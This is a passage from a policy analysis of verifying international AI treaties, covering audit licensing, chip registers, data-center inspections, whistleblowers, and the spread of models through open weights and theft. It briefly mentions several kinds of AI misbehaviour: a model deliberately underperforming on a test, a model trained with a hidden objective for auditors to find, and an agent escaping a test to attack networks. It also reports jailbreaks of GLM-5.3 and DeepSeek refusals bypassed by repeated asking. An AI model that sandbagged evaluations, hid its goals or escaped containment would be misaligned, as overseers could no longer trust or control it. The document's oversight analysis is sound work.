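The numbers in MIRI's draft are consistent with each other. Sixteen of the invented company's chips perform 16 × 4 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so a hidden cluster of that size would need 10^24 / (6.4 × 10^15) seconds, or almost five years, to reach the banned amount. Miotti and Wasil's cap of 10^21 FLOP would be far harder to enforce. The same 16 chips would pass it in less than two days, and a single chip in 29 days, so inspectors would have to track nearly every advanced AI chip in the world.

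Some proposals combine a ban with international development. Scholefield and colleagues describe one by Tolga Bilge in which only a joint international laboratory could train models with more than 10^23 FLOP, and nobody, not even the laboratory, could use more than 2.5 × 10^25. The invented company's training run would use four times that upper limit.

| Design | What it controls | Who audits | Who may stop a run | What non-members lose |
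|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | National regulation of civilian AI | National regulators audit companies, and the international organization audits regulators | The national regulator | Markets for goods made with AI, and possibly chips |
| International agency and Secure Chips Agreement | National regulation and advanced chips | National bodies, with the agency checking on them | The national regulator | Imports of advanced chips |
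| Conditional treaty | Training above a threshold | Auditors under a network of safety institutes | The network | Members could use either penalty above |
| 2023 compute cap | Training above a low cap | An agency still to be negotiated | Nobody has to decide, since the run is illegal | Left largely to the future agency |
| MIRI's draft | Training, chips and some research | Inspectors who track chips and how developers use them | Nobody has to decide, since the run is illegal | Chips, and members may disrupt banned projects |

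The first three designs need audit commissions, because someone has to judge whether a particular model or company is safe enough. A ban needs them much less, because its inspectors count chips and operations and don't have to decide whether a model that fails a biology test is safe or hiding its abilities. But a ban stops harmless models as well as dangerous ones. MIRI's coalition would eventually need experts too, to judge when development could safely resume, and they would face most of the difficulties that commissions face now.

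### Accepting another country's audits

A company that sells in thirty countries can't go through thirty sets of secret biology tests. Governments could avoid this duplication through mutual recognition, in which each accepts the others' audits as its own. A country could still accept another's findings without accepting its license. For example, it might agree with the other country's commission about how well the filters work but decide that the model is too risky for its own market.

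Even friendly governments with decades of experience in inspecting factories can take about 20 years to start relying on each other's inspections. The United States and the European Community agreed to do this for drug factories in 1998, but they put that part of the deal into practice only between 2017 and 2019, under a revised version. The FDA first assessed the inspectors of each EU member separately. Each side still decides for itself which drugs to approve.

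AI commissions would first need common tests, with the same tasks, scoring rules and limits on how long a model may work, because METR's three ways of scoring one model gave results that differed by a factor of more than 20. They would also need to define the terms in their conclusions the same way. Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* says that the field lacks a shared vocabulary and that "AI safety" has several meanings. Governments can publish definitions and scoring rules, but not the most sensitive questions on bioweapons. A few cleared specialists from different countries could hold those questions and run that part of every audit.

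A treaty also needs a shared way to decide who is competent to audit. Trager and colleagues point to the Forest Stewardship Council, where a single accreditation body supervises the more than forty organizations that apply its timber standards. An accreditor for AI could plant ten flaws in a practice model, give that model to every commission, and require each commission to find at least eight. A commission that finds each flaw 90 percent of the time would pass 93 percent of the time, while one that finds each flaw half the time would pass about 5 percent of the time.

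Anthropic tried a simpler version in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. An accreditation test would therefore have to examine both the auditors' skill and how much access their country gives them.

Finally, national authorities would have to review one another. Members of the International Electrotechnical Commission's certification systems already do this for electrical goods, and countries may not repeat tests that another member has carried out. The ban keeps governments from using safety checks to obstruct imports. A similar ban would be unwise for frontier AI, where a second test is one of the few ways to catch a dishonest or careless one. Treaty members could instead let each country repeat a fixed share of foreign audits,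 chosen at random so that no country could single out a rival's best product.

Reviewers would also need to see the original records. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China rely in part on what developers report about their own models, and warns that such reports can't replace outside oversight. If a commission in country A copied a company's figures into its audit and country B accepted that audit under mutual recognition, country B would be relying on figures that neither country had checked.

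### Who has done the inspecting

Earlier treaties have given the job to different people, and an AI treaty could combine several of their arrangements.

- **International staff.** Inspectors from the IAEA and the OPCW work for the organization and come from many countries, so no single rival controls the team.
- **The other side.** Under New START, American officials inspected Russian bases and Russian officials inspected American ones. Each government trusted the results because its own people had collected them.
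- **Neighbors working for a joint agency.** Brazilian inspectors visit Argentina's nuclear plants for the two countries' agency, and Argentine inspectors visit Brazil's.
- **Any interested member.** The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 lets countries active in Antarctica send observers to one another's stations at any time.

The choice matters more for AI than it did for chemicals because inspectors can more easily disagree about what they find. The Uppsala study by Andersson Sundén and colleagues illustrates the difference by contrasting sarin with a cluster of chips. Laboratories in rival countries can agree that a sample is sarin, but two AI experts may disagree about whether the same model's skills are dangerous, so a government that receives their report will want to know who employs them. For the United States and China, the most convincing team might include experts from both countries, who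 could write separate opinions. Other countries would still need international staff, because few of them could supply experts.

### The case against relying on national regulators

All the licensing designs assume that a national regulator is willing and able to enforce the rules. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from ControlAI, also depends on this assumption, which *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* challenges with a scenario set in China. China signs the treaty, and its regulators follow the rules at first. Then AI companies and local officials start pressing them for small favors. A regulator leaves part of a training run out of a report, then overlooks a model that deliberately did badly on a test. Eventually a company is close to superintelligence, and the regulator either doesn't know or is helping to hide it.

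The critique maintains that Chinese regulators usually serve political or industry interests. One of its examples is the failed attempt to regulate electricity independently. China created a separate regulator in 2003, but the state's economic planners kept control over prices, and the government abolished the regulator ten years later. A similar AI regulator could have a large staff and still be unable to refuse anyone a license.

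The critique also cites the financial company Ant Group, which is more ambiguous evidence. Ant had grown enormous under looser rules than those for banks, but in November 2020 the authorities halted its record share sale two days before trading was due to begin. China's leaders can evidently stop a powerful company quickly when they want to, so the electricity regulator's failure is a poor guide to what would happen if they themselves regarded an AI model as a threat.

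A treaty therefore has to deal both with cheating that a government doesn't know about and with cheating that it ordered. In the scenario, China's leaders may want to comply while companies and local officials deceive them. The leaders would then have a reason to welcome foreign inspectors, who could tell them what their own regulator didn't. If the leaders ordered the cheating themselves, peer review of the regulator would achieve little, and other countries would need evidence that doesn't pass through the regulator, such as chip records, satellite images or testimony from employees.

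Regulatory capture happens in democratic countries too. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Other countries had relied heavily on the FAA's approval. After the second crash, China grounded the plane the next day, Europe's regulator a day later, and the FAA a day after that. When the FAA cleared the plane to fly again in November 2020, Europe's regulator finished its own review before agreeing.

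Aviation regulators could quickly stop trusting the FAA because each had kept the staff and legal power to judge an aircraft itself. An AI treaty should let members do the same, so country B would have to keep paying for its own testing institute even after accepting country A's audits. This protection might still fail for AI, because the other regulators acted on the MAX after two visible accidents, while a stolen or secretly trained model might give no warning.

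### The record of non-proliferation

In their Oxford study, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear precedent for verified limits on a powerful military technology without a substitute. They compare such limits with non-proliferation and an international monopoly. Non-proliferation has the strongest precedent of the three. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. The NPT is not the only reason, since many countries also relied on an ally's protection or never wanted a bomb. Still, non-proliferation has a much better record than an international monopoly, which the United Nations discussed in 1946 but never created.

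Non-proliferation may not be the best choice for AI, even though it has a good record with uranium. Enriching uranium takes large plants and rare equipment, and every new nuclear power has to repeat that work or buy the product. The Technology Policy Institute argues that AI spreads almost for free and has so many uses that rules written for other dangerous technologies don't fit it. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used AI to look for poisons and found 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many others that the model predicted to be far more toxic. Somebody would still have had to make the chemicals, but the case shows that a specialized model can be dangerous without being a frontier model, and a treaty based on training compute would probably not cover such a model.

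Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to tell which of the three arrangements is most feasible, and recommend steps that would be useful under any of them. Much of the licensing chain would be. A ban also needs an inventory of chips, and an international laboratory would need skilled auditors and protection for its weights. A government could start on these before deciding which treaty it wants. But mutual recognition and trade penalties are worth building only if countries go on licensing their own developers.

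### Two proposals from 2026

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the standard model of an arms race, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so neither holds back. Restraint is therefore rational only if the two sides have a long relationship in which each can punish the other later, or if the race is so dangerous that even the winner could lose. In either case, each government must be able to check whether the other is holding back. Martin and Kelly argue in the second part that such checks are possible, which puts them closer to the licensing chain than to the view that only a complete ban is simple enough to verify.

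American and Chinese security experts published a narrower plan ahead of a meeting between President Trump and President Xi expected on September 24, 2026. The plan came out of a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The two governments had already agreed in May to hold official talks on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

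The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that the experts mainly want to prevent an accident from starting a war. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should be able to launch AI-assisted cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would also forbid AI to decide on the use of nuclear weapons. He wants both countries to share a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they can't use the phrase for different levels of automation. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents.

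Despite the nuclear comparison, the reported proposals don't include licensing, audits or limits on training. They cover the military uses that Trager and colleagues leave out, so the two plans could operate side by side. Neither government has publicly endorsed the experts' plan. China has an obvious office to negotiate it, because its foreign ministry's arms control department already handles AI, while responsibility in Washington is spread over several agencies.

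A hotline could also support a licensing treaty. If an AI agent escaped from a test in country A and attacked a computer network in country B, country A could explain within minutes that nobody had ordered the attack. But the military hotline between the United States and China has a poor record. Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officials don't want to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. Both governments would have to authorize the officials on duty to confirm an accident and shut down the system responsible without waiting for their leaders to decide.

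## Checking chips, data centers and training runs

Most verification plans have AI inspectors count chips, much as nuclear inspectors count plutonium. They would learn little from counting models, because copying a file leaves nothing missing from the inventory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers tracking electricity, code or stored data instead, but electricity has too many other uses, and code and data take up so little space that inspectors would have to search almost everywhere. Chips are easier to track because frontier training still takes thousands of specialized ones running for months, and only a few companies can make them.

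A chip count settles only part of the matter. Baker and colleagues break verification down into four claims that a state has to prove to outsiders:

- Its companies did the computing they declared.
- The declared models, data and code follow the rules.
- The declared data centers did no other large-scale computing.
- No large data center is missing from the declaration.

In the licensing chain, the audit commissions would judge whether models follow the rules, and foreign inspectors would check the state's other claims. A state that wants to cheat will look for the claim that inspectors check least well, so one weak check can let it cheat even if the other three are strong.

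Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks: security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables that connect them, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Each layer could in principle test all four claims, so a cheat would have to get past every layer in use. But engineers have not yet built or stress-tested much of the hardware.

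Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how long some of these checks would take to prepare.

| Check | What it can show | What it exposes | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and sites | Who should have which chips | Where each cluster is and how large | Under a year |
| Counting chips on site | Whether the declared chips are there | The layout of the data center | Under a year |
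| Joint monitoring of entrances | Whether chips leave between visits | Deliveries and removals | Under two years |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where a chip is | Little else | Two to four years |
| A sealed processor beside each chip | What the chip is doing | Code and weights, if its security fails | One to two years, then about a year to produce and install |
| The same functions inside new chips | What the chip is doing | Code and weights, if its security fails | Three to five years |
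| Satellite images | Large data centers | Little that rivals can't already see | Under a year |

These estimates are two years old and assume strong political support. The tools expected to take longest have made little progress since. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) still lists checks on what chips are doing among the tools that need significant research before they can be used.

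### Chip production and sales

A register of chips would start at the factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center and, if that failed, halt production. Each chip would get an identity number, and its owner would report every sale, move and disposal. The main concern about secrecy is commercial, because the register would show who buys how many chips and where they put them.

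Chips already in use are harder to register. Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China in general, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it can't identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a closer search would leave about a million unexplained. The owners of those chips aren't necessarily dishonest, but a tenth of the chips would equal the invented company's whole cluster.

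Once the register records every new chip, inspectors only have to find chips made before it began. Each year of unrecorded production adds to that search, so a government could make a later treaty easier to verify by starting its own register now.

A register of owners doesn't show who is using the chips, because many developers rent them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding "know your customer" rules, like those that make banks identify their clients.

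Chips could also help show where they are. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels about 200 km through glass fiber in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds has made a round trip of at most 2,000 km, and the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. A quick reply therefore rules out distant countries, but a slow one doesn't show where the chip is, because someone could have delayed it. The chip signs the reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can have other hardware answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a determined government that possesses the chips.

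The United States may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track advanced processors and notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress still has to vote on the current bill.

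In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible, though never in writing. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking technology. This is good evidence that tracking can catch ordinary smugglers, but a treaty would need tracking that also works against governments that cheat.

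The act would also leave a large gap for treaty inspectors. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. It would not register the chips inside the United States, which are the ones other countries would most want to see. It also lets "periodic" audits count as a security measure. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" doesn't require surprise visits, and an operator with enough warning can rearrange a site.

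### Visits to declared data centers

Suppose country A's register lists 1,000,000 chips, and country B suspects that some of them have gone elsewhere. Inspectors pick identity numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 1 percent of the chips are missing, the sampling rule from nuclear safeguards gives 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10,000)), or about 300 checks, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, which a small team could manage. Detecting smaller losses takes far more checks, but those losses also give the cheating country less computing power.

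| Chips missing from a register of 1,000,000 | Checks needed for 95 percent detection | Time those chips would take to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 300 | 289 days |
| 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 8 years |
| 100 | About 29,500 | 79 years |

The calculation only works for registered chips. If country A has another 10,000 chips that it never registered, inspectors could check all 1,000,000 entries and find every chip in its place. The unregistered chips could repeat the invented company's run in about 289 days. A thousand would need about eight years, but they could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 289 days. Better training methods will also keep reducing the computing needed to train a dangerous model.

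Iraq's declared uranium was all in place even while the country did undeclared nuclear work. Environmental samples now give inspectors some chance of finding such work, but a chip leaves no comparable trace. Scher and Thiergart want governments to treat AI chips about as seriously as nuclear material because the chips could be dangerous in the wrong hands. They also note that a lost or stolen chip is hard to tell from other computer equipment at a distance.

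Visits are still worth making, because most of a country's computing power will probably be at sites too large to hide. Inspectors could count chips with existing technology. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits could show whether chips had left, much as American and Soviet inspectors once watched the gates of each other's missile factories. Inspection would be easier if a country moved its AI chips into a few large sites, and the chips' owners could still use them remotely.

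Inspectors could restrict what chips do without reading code. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its weights. Running a finished model to answer questions in text requires much less data exchange. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could serve customers but couldn't efficiently train a large model together, and inspectors could confirm the arrangement by checking cables and network equipment.

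For the invented company, such limits could apply to any chips its license reserves for customers. The company would have less flexibility in using those chips, since services that handle images or video need faster connections. New training methods that need less communication could also make the limits useless.

### What the chips computed

After a visit, inspectors may know that the hypothetical company has 100,000 chips but not whether those chips are being used to serve customers or to train a second model. To find out, they need evidence about the computing itself, which is much more sensitive than a chip count.

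One way to check a training run is to repeat parts of it. During training, the company saves a copy of the unfinished model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used in each interval. Inspectors later pick a few intervals at random, rerun them on a smaller cluster, and compare the results with the saved copies. The results only match approximately, because AI chips don't always give identical results for the same calculation. Researchers have also shown that a company may be able to fake a plausible record without doing the training, so inspectors would need further tests to detect fakes.

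The company would have to hand over its code and weights, which may be its most closely guarded assets. Baker and colleagues therefore want a "trusted cluster" that each side secures against the other. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines so they could trust the result. The company would control the room and everything that left it, so that only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" came out. Somebody would have to build these clusters before a treaty could rely on them.

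Re-running the declared work can show that it happened but not that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors would also have to account for the chips' remaining time. The invented company's chips provide about 877 million chip-hours a year, and one run of 10^26 FLOP uses 69.4 million, or 8 percent. If inspectors could account for only 90 percent of the year's chip-hours, the company could use the rest to train a second model.

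Sensors could help with verification by measuring power, heat or electromagnetic signals, which reveal much less than code does. But Baker and colleagues expect these external sensors to suit only the early years of an agreement, when a modest amount of unexplained computing may not matter much. A state could also disguise training as other work if it was willing to train less efficiently. Monitoring every AI chip would take millions of sensors. Using one per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

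Chips with the right security features could be limited to approved control software, which would sign a certificate stating which code and data had produced each model. No other method gives inspectors as clear a view of how a model was trained, provided they can trust the chip.

The record so far gives little reason to trust the security built into chips. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel reported that researchers found 55 flaws in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technology. Engineers often can't repair such flaws after a chip is made. Replacing just 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The separate processor that Scher and Thiergart describe would be cheaper to secure because it can be slow and simple. It would sit beside the AI chip in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers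 with it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. A gateway device would turn the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if the data change but don't reveal the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the company kept the original data. Later, the inspectors would pick some of the hashes, and the company would have to send the matching data to a sealed facility, which would check whether the data fitted the declared work. Splitters in the optical cables would let the company see everything the inspectors received, so the two sides wouldn't need to trust the same processor.

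If 0.1 percent of the company's records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there had been. The gateway is meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving through the monitored cables unnoticed, which makes it a good fit for a treaty against the spread of weights. It can't prevent the run itself, and guards would still have to make sure that nothing left by another route.

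The gateway exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, probably less than the invented company spends on its chips in a day. At that price, governments could afford to build one and invite experts to attack it before negotiating a treaty that relies on it.

### Satellites and power records

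Other countries can photograph a data center without permission. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images reliably reveal sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. An H100 working at 40 percent of its top speed performs about as many operations as one of the invented company's chips. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could therefore finish the company's run in 289 days, and it would be at the limit of what satellites can reliably find.

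Cooling equipment is the best clue that a building houses AI chips. A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which look odd next to such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled units as hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container with no unusual equipment outside.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis, in which a computer program recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and Thiergart more cautiously suggest that searching for data centers may work if inspectors only need to find sites with more than 50,000 chips.

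These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A site at the top of that range would match the invented company's cluster, although they think one that large would be hard to conceal.

Inspectors can use electricity records to look for suspicious buildings, since AI chips draw a lot of power day and night. Aluminum smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so high power use alone doesn't identify an AI data center. One estimate puts the number of data centers that use more than 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough to investigate individually. A site with 100 chips would be hard to find this way, because millions of ordinary businesses use at least as much power. Inspectors would also need to get the records from local utilities, and a government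 hiding a data center could alter them or supply the site from a private generator.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

A large training run needs people as well as chips. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If 300 people know about a secret run and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 percent. With 20 people, the chance is 18 percent. The real chance could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely, and fear of the same security service could keep all of them from reporting.

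Baker and colleagues suggest arranging regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, and showing employees some of what their employer has declared so that they can notice what is missing. Scher would also reward whistleblowers with money and protect them. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family.

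Inspectors could also interview employees, as chemical weapons inspectors already may. A government official might sit in to protect secrets and prevent misconduct, but an employee is unlikely to accuse the government in front of an official. Scher lists lie detection as an option but admits that scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

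Whistleblower programs and interviews could start quickly and cheaply. They could also expose any secret an employee knows, so a treaty would have to limit which questions inspectors may ask. They may become less useful as AI systems take over more of the work, leaving fewer people who could report a secret project.

National intelligence agencies can investigate a suspected state without its consent, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But an agency may be unable to share its evidence without revealing its source, and most countries couldn't check its claims. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has a strong incentive to expose the other's violations. This would work less well for smaller countries if both powers preferred to keep violations quiet.

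### Capabilities and research

Inspectors can count chips without agreeing on what makes a model dangerous. Judging a model's abilities is harder, even with good hardware. A sealed computing environment could compare weights to prove that customers are using the same model the commissions tested. But it couldn't make an unreliable test reliable, and Scher confirms that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

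Capability tests could still alert inspectors to possible violations. If a treaty restricted both training and research and a country's models kept improving anyway, inspectors would have a reason to investigate. But they could test only the models they had access to, and researchers can't accurately predict how much a given amount of computing or a new method should improve a model.

A treaty based on licenses wouldn't have to ban research, but a stricter one might, because better methods could defeat a limit on training compute. Scher lists 28 measures governments could use to verify such a ban. Checking whether research has stopped is much harder than counting hardware, because small experiments use so little of it. A study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, found that developers had created about half of them with less computing power than eight H100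 chips provide, or around 10^21 operations. Eight of the invented company's chips could perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

Covert researchers would have more trouble putting their ideas to use. Many methods that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a group that wanted to build a frontier model would eventually need a large cluster. Inspectors could require anyone who trains a model on a monitored cluster to submit the code, and have an AI system search it for unfamiliar methods. This check wouldn't cover a secret cluster, but the group couldn't use the world's largest data centers to scale up its discoveries.

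Inspectors could also focus on researchers. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people could contribute to frontier research, although the figure ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. Companies could register their research plans, and auditors could work inside the most important laboratories, as American regulators have done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher's estimate, which he calls speculative, is that making the research a crime might cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level.

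Two problems could undo much of this. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need chips and a capable model but few people, so inspectors will have hardly anyone to interview. A government that monitors researchers' devices and reads their unpublished work could also use those powers against its critics. Scher remains unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban and considers secret data centers the hardest problem.

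### What national licenses add

A license records what a company has promised before its training run starts, so inspectors can compare the promise with records kept by others. Country A's license for the invented company names a site, 100,000 chips and a limit of 10^26 FLOP. The chipmaker has a sales record, the electricity company has meter readings, and the commissions know when they paused the run to test the model. At about one kilowatt per chip, the run should use around 69,000 megawatt-hours. If the meters show a second month at full power while the company has declared its chips idle, the company needs to explain the extra electricity use.

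A dishonest company under an honest government would struggle to make all these records agree. It might claim that the chips spent the second month serving customers, which could look much the same on an electricity meter. Inspectors would then need evidence of what the chips had computed, though they would know which site and month to ask about. The license also helps show who is at fault. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government should normally discover violations on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, and report them. If it stays silent, other countries have grounds to suspect it was involved.

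A government that colludes with one of its AI companies can license one data center accurately and hide a second. It can leave the second out of its declaration and have the utility and the customs office omit it too, so that all the records match. If the government's own agencies appoint the audit commissions, the commissions may never learn of the hidden site, and a thorough inspection of the licensed one would find nothing wrong.

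Inspectors would need evidence from sources that the inspected government doesn't control. Foreign chipmakers' sales records are probably the most useful source while most countries still import their advanced chips. A country that makes its own chips could keep some out of the register from the start, so inspectors would need access to its factories as well as its data centers.

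## How advanced AI spreads despite controls

Even if inspectors tracked every new chip, a dangerous model could reach people who had no part in training it. Its developer could publish the weights, a thief could copy them, or a competitor could train another model on its answers. As training methods improve, developers with far fewer chips can also build an equally capable model.

### Publishing the weights

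A national licensing authority can refuse permission to publish model weights, but only to developers in its own country. Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, so a treaty would depend heavily on China's rules for publishing weights. The United States also has a gap, because the White House's voluntary reviews of new models reportedly don't cover open-weight ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

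Z.ai did voluntarily delay one release, publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay did not produce strong protections. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests.

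Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an authority can suspend the developer's license but can't stop people from using the copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer permanently loses the power to ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, because people can pass on copies and run them on private machines. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI got past the refusal without undoing the training, just by asking again a few times.

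Many people who download a large model can't run it themselves. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes and fits on a portable drive, but Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that one published setup for running it uses at least 64 AI chips. Most users would have to rent those chips, so cloud companies that check their customers could still stop some users from running the model. This protection weakens as smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

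### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually express the gap as how long ago the best closed model performed as well as the best open-weight model does now. The answer depends on which tests they use. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, while CAISI includes some that aren't public. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch index for hacking, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, used METR's time horizons.

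| Measurement | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Overall ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
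| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The shorter estimates may understate how far open-weight models trail the frontier. V4 Pro seemed only two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI is part of the US government, which would like to show an American lead, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* hints. But even DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails the frontier by three to six months, as quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

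It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months on hacking through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. CAISI sees Chinese models falling further behind American ones, while the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady gap.

A single number for the gap also leaves out large differences between skills. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, just before its planned publication. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten runs. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish that attack, only three months earlier. But on 41 tasks to turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best closed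 models did so on 20 tasks on average. A treaty's cyber commission would have to track the gap skill by skill, and a biology commission couldn't use its figures.

### Stealing the weights

A thief can get a model without waiting several months for an open-weight equivalent, and may even get it before its release. The main defense against theft in the licensing chain is the security condition on the license to train the model.

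Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but only the top levels are meant to keep out a capable state. Anthropic announced stricter protections in May 2025 but said they weren't designed to stop the most sophisticated attackers. Belfield expects that companies will need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to reach the top levels. Host countries might then refuse to let foreign inspectors into buildings where those agencies work.

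Auditors can check some defenses fairly easily, such as a limit on outgoing traffic from the servers that hold a model's weights. At one gigabit a second, a thief could send a file the size of Kimi K3 out of a data center in about three and a half hours. At ten megabits a second, the same theft would take two weeks, which would give security staff much longer to notice it. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

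There is little public evidence on the scale of weight theft. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. That case shows how fast a leak becomes permanent, but not how well companies guard models they don't share. A state that had stolen a frontier model would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance.

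### Copying a model through its answers

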